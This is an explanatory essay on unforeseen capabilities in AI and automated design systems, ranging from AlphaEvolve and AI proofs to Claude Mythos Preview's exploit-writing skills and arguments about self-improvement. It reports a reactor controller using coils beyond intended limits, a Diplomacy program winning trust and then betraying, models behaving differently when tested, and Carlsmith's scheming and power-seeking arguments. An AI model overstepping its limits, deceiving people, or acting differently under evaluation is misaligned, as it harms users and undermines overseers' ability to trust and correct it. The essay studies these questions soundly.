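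The physicist Leonard Mandel had invented this technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn didn't know about it and nobody had connected it with entanglement of this kind. The design therefore used an old idea in a new way. Krenn and his colleagues worked out the general principle and published it in 2017. Krenn says that none of them invented the paper's theoretical idea.

By the definitions used here, this was accidental novelty, because nothing in the program was designed to find Mandel's technique. The program combined parts at random and kept the design because it passed a test for the entanglement Krenn had asked for.

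How surprising a result is depends on what the observer already believed. Krenn and Champion describe two measures that computer scientists use. Shannon's surprisal is the improbability of an observation x, and Bayesian surprise is the amount by which x changes someone's beliefs about a set of hypotheses h:

surprisal = −log₂ P(x)

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | x) log₂ [P(h | x) / P(h)]

Any particular random string of 20 binary digits has a surprisal of 20 bits, but reading it doesn't change anyone's beliefs. Bayesian surprise measures that change. If Krenn had thought there was a 1% chance that his limit was wrong, a result that made him certain it was wrong would carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of Bayesian surprise. The same result would carry only 2 bits for a physicist who knew Mandel's work and had put the chance at 25%.

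### A reactor controller that used the wrong coils

A tokamak is a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. Researchers working with the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to operate the coils. Physicists had spent years designing controllers for this job. The first successful version kept the plasma stable for two seconds. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, says the physicists were in awe because they had thought it wasn't possible.

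The controller used coils that the reactor's builders had installed for a different purpose. This put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine, which is why human engineers had never tried it. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again because they feared it would break the reactor. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and the new version controlled the plasma without that strain.

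The developers had asked the controller to stabilise the plasma. It did so in a way that nobody had foreseen and that the physicists did not want once they understood it. Nobody had told the controller to protect the coils because every engineer in the field already knew to do so.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that used a language model to rewrite small programs. FunSearch worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a many-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. Each program gave every point a priority, and the system built a set by following those priorities. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the language models were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. He attributed the results to hill-climbing through possible programs.

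AlphaEvolve can revise much larger programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) add some detail to the loop described earlier. In each round, the system builds a prompt from programs in its database. A fast language model then proposes a wide range of code changes, and a more powerful one proposes fewer, better ones. The evaluator checks each new program for correctness and scores it, and only the best correct programs go into the database to seed later rounds.

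A database that held only the top scorers could soon fill with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve can avoid this by evolving separate populations, called islands, or by keeping the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes seven instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case in 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The saving grows for larger matrices, because one can divide them into blocks and apply the method repeatedly. For matrices with 4,096 rows, which take six rounds, the new method uses (48/49)⁶, or about 88%, as many multiplications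 as Strassen's.

AlphaEvolve received a minimal outline of a program and, over 15 mutations, redesigned much of a gradient-based search procedure. That procedure, rather than AlphaEvolve itself, then found the method that uses 48 multiplications.

Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11-dimensional space that all touch a central sphere without overlapping. The system also found a rule for assigning work to Google's data centres that recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity, and a faster way of dividing up large matrix multiplications that cut the training time of Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve, by 1%.

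A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had proposed a circuit for the company's next AI chips. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, called the design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that engineers built it into the silicon. Like the evolved antenna, the circuit had a strange form but did exactly what the engineers wanted.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In October 2026, researchers from Anthropic, Harvard and QuEra Computing described a loop that designs circuits for quantum computers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, people wrote the specifications in plain language, the model Claude Mythos 5 wrote the designs, and an evaluator multiplied each design's number of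 qubits (units of quantum memory) by its number of gates. The loop ran with no human input between rounds.

In seven of eight tasks, the model's designs used fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published ones. For one decoder, the number of qubits fell from about 190,000 to 2,395. The eighth task took a single 53-hour run, in which people occasionally prompted the model to think more broadly. The model found a way to recover the history of a calculation from the numbers themselves, so the circuit no longer had to store it. The researchers also found that the model tended to use well-known approaches, and they made it develop several different ones in parallel. This weakness is expected in a system that draws on existing knowledge to propose designs, because it concentrates its attempts where earlier designers have already looked.

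### A hypothesis refuted without human input

AlphaEvolve improves its answers in small steps, so it works best on problems where answers can be ranked from worse to better. A proof checker usually just accepts or rejects a proof, which gives such a system little guidance for improving a failed attempt. In 2026, AI models nevertheless began to settle famous questions that require a proof.

One of them concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made of a list of conditions about statements that can each be true or false. Each condition joins up to three possibilities with "or", such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". The task is to decide whether some combination of true and false statements meets every condition. With n statements, there are 2^n combinations. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that for some fixed ε > 0 no algorithm can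 solve every such puzzle in time proportional to 2^(εn). If it is true, the time needed for the hardest puzzles grows exponentially with the number of statements.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes this. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

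2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below εn for any fixed ε, but this happens extremely slowly. If we ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms, the fraction log log n / √(log n) is 1 when n is 65,536 and still one half when n is 2^256.

The result is a discovery about computation rather than a practical tool. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type would beat existing methods on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2^6000 statements, a number with 1,807 digits. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems are hard. Brunner and colleagues argue that most of those results still hold in a slightly weaker form if they are based on an older hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict.

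Some experts were more surprised than others. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi says his first reaction was surprise, while Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain the thinking behind it.

AI can also prove something that people already believed. In November 2026 an internal Claude model proved a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in 1979 about determinants and permanents. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it using a 2 × 2 matrix, whose determinant is ad − bc and whose permanent is ad + bc. Large determinants can be computed efficiently, and the model proved that large permanents can't be if the method uses only additions and multiplications.

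These proofs are strong evidence that a machine can produce knowledge nobody put into it, since no person knew the arguments beforehand. They are much weaker evidence that a machine can develop abilities nobody asked for, because laboratories train such models to be good at mathematics and people posed both questions.

### An unforeseen solution or an unrequested ability?

One can separate the two by asking whether the system can now do something beyond its assigned task, or only do that task in a new way. The heating controller can do something beyond its task, because a burglar could use its ability to detect people. Move 37, the ten-dimensional design and the 48 multiplications are only new ways to win at Go, entangle photons and multiply matrices.

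The closest thing to an exception in mathematics came from work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked an internal model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model did not prove it in that run but found a better lower bound for a related question about the zeros. Anthropic says the person in charge contributed little except encouragement, such as "keep going". The model had copies of itself search for counterexamples and re-prove the result from scratch, and it checked 54 papers to see whether the bound was already known. It also offered to write the result up as a paper.

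Nobody had asked for that bound, but Anthropic had set the model to work on exactly this kind of mathematics, so the ability behind it was intended. A loop can therefore produce results beyond its specification without gaining a new kind of ability.

The 3-SAT algorithm has a different sort of by-product. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* shows that the same procedure, using tables of whole numbers, can count how many choices meet exactly one condition, exactly two, and so on. This refutes a second hypothesis, about puzzles where the aim is to meet as many conditions as possible. The refutation also follows from either company's result by a known argument, but neither company's paper mentions it. This further use of the method resembles an unused by-product (case A) because people noticed it only when they studied the method.

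A better candidate comes from Diplodocus, a program Meta developed in 2022 for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players may not talk to one another. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues about a game in which he played Austria and the program played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home territories, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support his, which had no tactical purpose and looked to him like an offer to cooperate. After he began to work with it and left himself a little exposed, it launched a crippling attack.

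The developers wanted a program that was good at the game. Winning a person's trust without words helps with that, but it would also be useful in many other settings, much as detecting people is. The example is weaker because Zijlstra was interpreting a single game, and because the program's training drew heavily on human play, so it may have picked up the signals from people instead of discovering them.

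### Do these systems explore only questions that people have already framed?

*What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised*, an essay on a Springer Nature research site, argues that automated discovery explores only "known unknowns" because people decide in advance what to measure, which designs to consider and what counts as success. A truly new phenomenon often reveals a dimension missing from the search space, and it tends to appear first as noise, contamination or a failed experiment, which automated systems filter out. On this view, using a larger model makes the search more thorough but cannot show that the space itself is wrong.

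People chose every problem that AlphaEvolve worked on. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions, so the specifications they wrote contained a good deal of human understanding.

People also did most of the reframing afterwards. When the FunSearch researchers read one of the system's best programs, they noticed it used only the remainder of each grid position after division by four, which suggested a symmetry they had not known about. They restricted the search to symmetrical solutions and soon made the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound for cap sets.

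Krenn's group counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs, and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same figures under graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. There, they are the number of ways to divide all the lines between 2, 4, 6 or 8 points into groups, so that each group pairs off every point. Four points, for example, have six lines between them, which can be divided this way only once. The group now treats quantum experiments as graphs, which has led to several new discoveries. Krenn and Champion describe a later program, Theseus, that reduces its designs to simple graphs so that physicists can usually understand them at once, whereas earlier computer-made designs often took weeks to understand.

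Krenn and Champion also mention the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity: exploring a space of ideas, making associations within it, and transforming it. AlphaEvolve mostly explores. Krenn's program in effect made an association between Mandel's technique and complex entanglement. People made the transformation into graph theory.

The essay's claim that AI systems mostly "interpolate aggressively within what is already known" is less convincing, because AlphaGo Zero had no human games to interpolate between. In a smaller experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, learning programs that played repeated games against each other found a strategy for extorting concessions from an opponent. Theorists had identified this strategy about a decade earlier, but the programs had no information about it.

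The essay also treats the frame as a single thing, when it has three parts: the question, the set of possible designs and the designer's expectations. A search can go beyond one and stay within the others. Krenn's program kept to the question and the parts he chose, but his simulator followed the laws of physics, which allowed more than he expected, so the search could exceed his limit of nine dimensions. The tokamak controller likewise used the coils it was given in a way that the researchers would have ruled out if they had thought of it. For unintended capabilities, the designer's expectations matter most, because a design can stay within the permitted space and still do something that nobody considered.

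Some systems now choose research questions too. The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and two universities, takes existing code on a machine learning topic, proposes research ideas, runs the experiments and writes up the results. It produced hundreds of papers in a week. One proposed a way to study why some models suddenly begin to generalise during training, and months later human researchers published essentially the same idea in more depth. People had still chosen the broad topic, so this weakens the essay's claim but doesn't refute it.

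The essay's warning about discarding anomalies is better supported. Krenn's program reported the ten-dimensional state because it tested only for entanglement and did not include his belief about the limit. A careful programmer might well have added a check that rejected anything above nine dimensions as a bug, which would have deleted the program's most important discovery.

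## Do large AI models gain abilities that nobody trained them for?

A general-purpose language model has a much broader specification than a program that plays Go or designs circuits. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing software, where another program can check whether an attempt worked. Few of the finished model's abilities were goals of either stage.

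People often call such abilities "emergent", which can mean that no training task rewarded them directly, that nobody predicted them, or that the developers did not want them. As with the heating controller, one of these can be true without the others. For example, a company that trains a model on mathematics may want and expect it to become good at physics too.

### The security skills of Claude Mythos Preview

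On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

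*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes challenges in which the model had to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network with 32 steps to a full takeover, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

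Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment. The institute later reported that a newer version of the model completed this network in three of ten attempts and the first network in six of ten. Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

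Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. The researchers combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

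Individual benchmarks show the same jump. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 898 known flaws, with a two-hour limit for each. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, but outside researchers developed the benchmark.

Mythos Preview's improvement at finding flaws is less clear than its improvement at writing exploits. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on looking for them had also risen sharply, and Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used piece of software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier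 models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

### Did anyone train the model to do this?

Anthropic's announcement called the security skills "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" refers to carrying out long tasks with little supervision. That description is also consistent with some security training. The website Claw Times quotes a stronger statement from Anthropic: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." Anthropic attributed them instead to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

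Other writers have restated this differently. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the companies that received early access, says that Anthropic did not train the model for this purpose. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train it on security-related tasks. The difference matters because a model could practise repairing security holes throughout training without anyone explicitly training it to exploit them.

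Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) described the security skills of the company's earlier models as "byproducts of developing generally useful AI assistants". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic assigned a small team to make the model better at finding and repairing flaws. The team deliberately avoided improvements that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. On many security tasks, Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months earlier.

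Anthropic's undated job advertisement *Research Engineer* is for a role on its Cybersecurity RL (reinforcement learning) team. The person hired would design training tasks in defensive security and deliver them into "production training runs". This makes it harder to assume that Mythos Preview had no security training, though it does not establish what the model was trained on.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued soon after the announcement that most of the improvement came from direct reinforcement learning on cyberattacks and defence. He called his argument highly speculative and said that he had no inside information. He gave two main reasons:

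- The task suits the method. Checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, there is plenty of public software to practise on, and Anthropic already had the equipment for training models on code.
- The gains were uneven. Mythos Preview improved enormously at security, substantially at coding and less at most other things. Millidge expects a larger model to improve broadly but modestly, and attributes a spike in one skill to targeted training.

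The argument from suitability makes direct training plausible but cannot show that it happened. The argument from uneven gains is weaker than it looks, because a complete attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and each succeeds independently with probability q. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

P = q³²

If q is 90%, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. At 96.3% it succeeds about 30% of the time, and at 98.4% about 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and depend on one another, but a modest general improvement can still sharply increase the number of completed attacks.

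Anthropic's statement deserves more weight than Millidge's inference because Anthropic knows what it trained the model on. But the word "explicitly" in that statement allows for an intermediate explanation, in which the company trained the model to find and repair flaws and the model learned to exploit them as a result. This explanation would also fit Anthropic's earlier work, although no published evidence confirms it.

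Whether exploit writing was an unintended capability depends on which of these explanations is right. If Millidge is right, the specification called for it, so it was not unintended, even if it is dangerous. On Anthropic's account, it was an unrequested by-product of general skill. On the intermediate account, it was also unrequested, but so close to the requested skill that the developers should have expected it.

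Anthropic seems to have wanted defenders to have this ability but feared what others might do with it. Cheng and colleagues write that the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks concerned the company most in its internal tests. Yet Anthropic also used the model to help defenders, and Epoch AI suggests that the model's skill with exploits helps it check that a suspected flaw is real.

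### What would settle the dispute?

The most direct evidence would be a record of the training tasks and what each one rewarded. If many tasks rewarded working exploits, Anthropic's statement would be misleading. If none did, Millidge's hypothesis would be wrong, but the record would still need to show how much defensive security work the model had practised. It would also need to include any training data written by other AI models, since such data can pass on traits nobody chose.

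An experiment could measure how much each kind of training contributed. Researchers would start with several copies of one model, give some of them general coding tasks, some security tasks and some both, and then test them all on the same exploits. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Training | Exploits completed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| Coding only | 10% |
| Security only | 5% |
| Both | 50% |

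Security training would then add 3 percentage points on its own but 40 to a model that already had the coding training, so the gain could not be attributed entirely to either kind. Millidge's account suggests such an interaction, because he thinks the model needed its coding skills to make any progress on security tasks.

Anthropic could also test saved versions of the model from different points in its training. A sudden rise in attack skill when training began to include security tasks would favour Millidge's account, while a steady rise alongside coding skill would favour Anthropic's. The AI Security Institute's two sets of results show that a later version was better at attacks, but not what had changed between the versions.

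Millidge forecast that existing open models, whose weights anyone can download, could reach similar skill with similar training, and that this would probably happen within a year. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on one exploit benchmark. It also cites a finding by the AI Security Institute that two Chinese models performed about as well on security tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

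The forecast's deadline is spring 2027, and that gap in months makes it believable. But even if it comes true, it would not show where Mythos Preview's skills came from, because open models are also improving at coding in general. A better test would be a model that matched Mythos Preview at exploits after security training but remained far behind it at other programming. That would show that targeted training is enough to produce the exploit skills, though not that Anthropic had used it.

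### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The argument about multi-step attacks has a precedent in a debate about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They wrote that one could not predict such an ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

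One example was a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while their training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, and then the score jumped in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump, but only at 68 billion parameters, so size alone did not determine when the ability appeared.

This definition is about prediction and applies whether or not anyone trained for the ability. Anthropic's 2025 post used "emergent" for skills that smaller models did not show and that were "not necessarily an explicit target of model training". The two meanings are easy to confuse because GPT-3's ability to add fits both, but the fact that nobody set out to teach it to add does not explain why its score rose suddenly.

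In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p. The whole answer is right with probability p⁵, while the average number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p).

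| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 98% | 0.1 | 90% |

As the model improves, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. Researchers who test a small model on only a few dozen questions may also record a score of zero when its real success rate is 1% or 2%.

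Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, and most of the sudden jump in performance as models grew disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough metric.

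This is a strong objection to the claim that the jumps were inherently unpredictable. Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that an underlying measure of error kept improving in small models whose scores had not yet moved. But the objection does not show that the abilities were unreal, because a model that gets every digit right can do a shopkeeper's accounts, which a model that gets four out of five right cannot do. It also doesn't address whether anyone trained for the abilities.

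The same is true of the simulated company network. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the average number of completed steps rose from 16 to 22, and complete captures rose from none to three in ten. The step count is more useful for forecasting because it was already rising before any model finished, but a network's owner has more reason to care about complete captures.

### How well can anyone predict the gains?

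A smooth measure helps with prediction only if its trend holds. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on how scores on particular tasks change as models grow. They found predictable trends in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different data to track progress, could change the trend completely.

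Chance in training can also produce a sudden jump in ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small networks of the same size many times from different random starting points. At some sizes, some of the networks learned the task and others did not. The share that learned it changed gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford to repeat a full training run, so they may see such jumps too.

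Forecasts of security skills have had mixed success. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that models complete 80% of the time. If this length is H₀ today and doubles every D months, then after t months it will be

H = H₀ · 2^(t/D)

In November 2025 the institute estimated the doubling time, D, at 8 months, which implies growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and the institute could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

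A forecaster could have expected rapid improvement from the institute's data but would have had trouble saying how rapid, partly because the tests had become too easy. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight cap on how much text it could process, so the institute could not determine the limit of its ability. The institute also had few timings of real people for most of those six tasks.

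Whether Mythos Preview broke a trend also depends on which models it is compared with. It scored well above the trend line for earlier Claude models on Anthropic's own index of general ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, attributes this largely to the model's size, since Anthropic had worked out how to make good use of a bigger model. He also reports a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, who compared it with models from all developers and concluded that Claude had only moved from behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. Mowshowitz thinks the comparison with earlier Claude models is the better one, so he counts the result as a break from the trend.

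Anthropic had partly predicted Mythos Preview's abilities, even if nobody had trained the model for them. It warned in its October 2025 post that progress in AI security skills "could become quite fast", though it did not foresee the size of the change.

All these forecasts concern abilities that researchers had already decided to measure. The AI Security Institute has tracked security skills since 2023, so it had past results to extrapolate from. The heating engineers had no measurements of the ability to detect people, because they never thought to test for it. Better forecasts of general progress may help developers predict when to expect surprises, but they will not show which abilities to look for. Searching a model for hidden abilities is a separate problem.

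### Planning and self-knowledge as by-products

Some abilities could come from training on almost any difficult task. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses two in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021. "Agentic planning" means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans toward objectives. "Strategic awareness" means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the surrounding world.

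Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect AI systems with these properties: the properties are useful, the easiest ways of building capable systems may produce them, and they may arise as by-products of sophistication even when nobody is aiming for them. He illustrates the third reason with a system trained only to predict text. Much of what people write describes plans, negotiations and their consequences, so a system that became good enough at predicting such text might do so partly by working out plans itself.

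The argument depends on how hard the task is and how else it could be done. Training keeps whatever lowers the error, so planning will tend to appear if it lowers the error more than the available shortcuts do. A program that recognises faulty parts on a production line can work without plans or any knowledge of its own situation, but one that runs a company's software for a month probably can't. Carlsmith claims only that these properties might be hard to avoid in sufficiently sophisticated systems, not that every capable system must have them.

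In *Scheming AIs*, a longer 2023 report, Carlsmith makes a similar case about a model's awareness of its own situation. He separates general information, such as how companies train language models, from self-locating information, such as the fact that this system is one of those models. The training text supplies plenty of general information. Self-locating information is useful for many tasks, because an assistant that knows it is a program with certain tools can use them better. Carlsmith therefore expects advanced models to become aware of their situation unless developers actively try to prevent it.

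Since he wrote, developers have begun to train for some of this directly. Companies now reward models for completing long tasks on their own, which takes planning, and the AI Security Institute notes that its simulated networks require sustained planning and execution. Planning in such a model is hardly unintended, since companies wanted it, expected it and sell it. The by-product argument applies better to uses of planning that no task rewarded, and to kinds of self-knowledge that developers did not set out to teach.

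One example is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Developers may want a model to know that it is an AI system but not to recognise tests, because it could then behave differently during them. Both abilities can draw on the same knowledge, so it may be difficult to teach one without the other. Behaving differently during a test is weak evidence of self-awareness, since Ofria's digital organisms evolved to do so without any representation of themselves.

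Carlsmith's by-product argument covers only what a system can do, so any conclusion about what it tends to do needs a further argument. A model could learn to plan because planning helped it predict text or repair software, and use the skill only on tasks that people gave it. In the heating controller example, this planning would belong in case B, because training kept it for its effect on the score. It would also be a precondition for case D, in which a design AI adds a detector for an end of its own, because pursuing that end would require the ability to plan.

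## Can a system build something more capable than itself?

In most of the examples so far, people built the system that did the designing. Recursive self-improvement is when such a system redesigns itself. Many researchers in AI and cognitive science have dismissed the idea that this could continue without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy".

A builder can make a machine that outperforms the builder at a task, and programmers have lost to their own checkers programs. It is harder to say whether such a machine can then build one that outperforms it, and so on. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) examines the arguments on both sides and uses "universality" for the level of ability, if there is one, at which a program can improve itself without limit.

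### The case for calling it a fallacy

Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, and most predatory mammals teach their young to hunt, but chimpanzees will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. Individual humans learn fast in childhood and then level off. No known intelligence has improved itself explosively, so anyone who believes in universality has to explain how such improvement would work.

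That is a reasonable demand, but studying animals below a threshold cannot show whether the threshold exists. Hall also uses chimpanzees to argue the opposite. They have almost the same genes as humans, yet there are only about 100,000 of them, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. He infers that our ancestors crossed a mental threshold that theirs did not. This makes a threshold plausible, though the argument rests on a single case.

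A second argument comes from the history of AI. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, listed self-improvement among seven problems to study. According to Hall, the programs of the next half-century either learned from experience in one narrow area or were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. AM proposed concepts in elementary mathematics, and its successor, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules of thumb. Both seemed to work well at first, but then their progress stalled.

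Hall attributes a limit to the growing difficulty of search. Suppose a program invents concepts by combining two that it already has. With ten concepts it has 100 ordered pairs to try, and with 1,000 it has a million. If each concept has only one worthwhile partner, the share of good pairs falls from one in ten to one in 1,000, so each useful concept the program adds makes the next one harder to find.

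This is good evidence about programs like AM, but evolution faced the same difficulty and still went beyond single-celled life. Hall concludes that evolution must have some way of keeping the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and that programmers could probably adapt it for software. He is right that a search need not stall early. But nobody fully understands how evolution does it, and life's long history doesn't show that the process has no limit.

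The most theoretical argument concerns inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer some conclusions over others that fit its data equally well. A strong bias makes learning fast but limits what a learner can learn, while a weak one makes learning too slow for all but small problems. On this view, every usable learner must therefore have limited generality.

The no-free-lunch theorems support this for any single, fixed bias. Hall replies that individual scientists often have the wrong bias, but a community can try many until one fits. A design loop could likewise change a learner's bias from one generation to the next. The loop would also have a bias, which would not suit every conceivable world, but a self-improving system only needs to work in the actual world.

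### Von Neumann's threshold

Factories usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have given rise to more complex ones. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann tried to explain the difference by proposing a critical level of "complication", a term he never defined exactly but used to mean roughly how difficult a machine's tasks can be. Below this level, a machine can build only simpler machines. Above it, each machine can build one more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*).

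Von Neumann showed how a machine could reproduce itself. His machine consists of a builder and a tape that describes the builder. The builder first follows the tape to make a second builder, then copies the tape without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine. Because the tape is copied directly, it doesn't need to include a description of itself, which would need to include another description, and so on forever. Living cells use their DNA in much the same way. If a change to the tape happens to describe a better builder, the old builder can make that one too.

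A product therefore need not be simpler than its maker. But von Neumann's design does not explain where a better description comes from. Improvement also needs an evaluator, as in any design loop.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collects arguments that a system can't improve itself on purpose at all. According to one, a program that cannot solve a problem also cannot rewrite itself into a program that can. If it could, the rewriting would be part of its solution, and the original program would be able to solve the problem after all.

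The argument is mistaken because having an ability is different from being able to acquire it. Someone who doesn't know French can't translate a French letter this afternoon, but might be able to after studying for a year. Similarly, a program may be unable to solve a problem in an hour but able to spend a month building another program that can.

Yampolskiy also describes a "Munchausen obstacle": a system may be too complex for its own intelligence to understand, as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. As a system improved, it might need ever more intelligence to keep up with its own complexity. But builders don't have to understand what they build. Evolution produced human brains without any understanding, and engineers routinely train networks they can't fully explain. Poor understanding of a system is more of an obstacle to controlling it than to building it.

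### Science as a self-improving system

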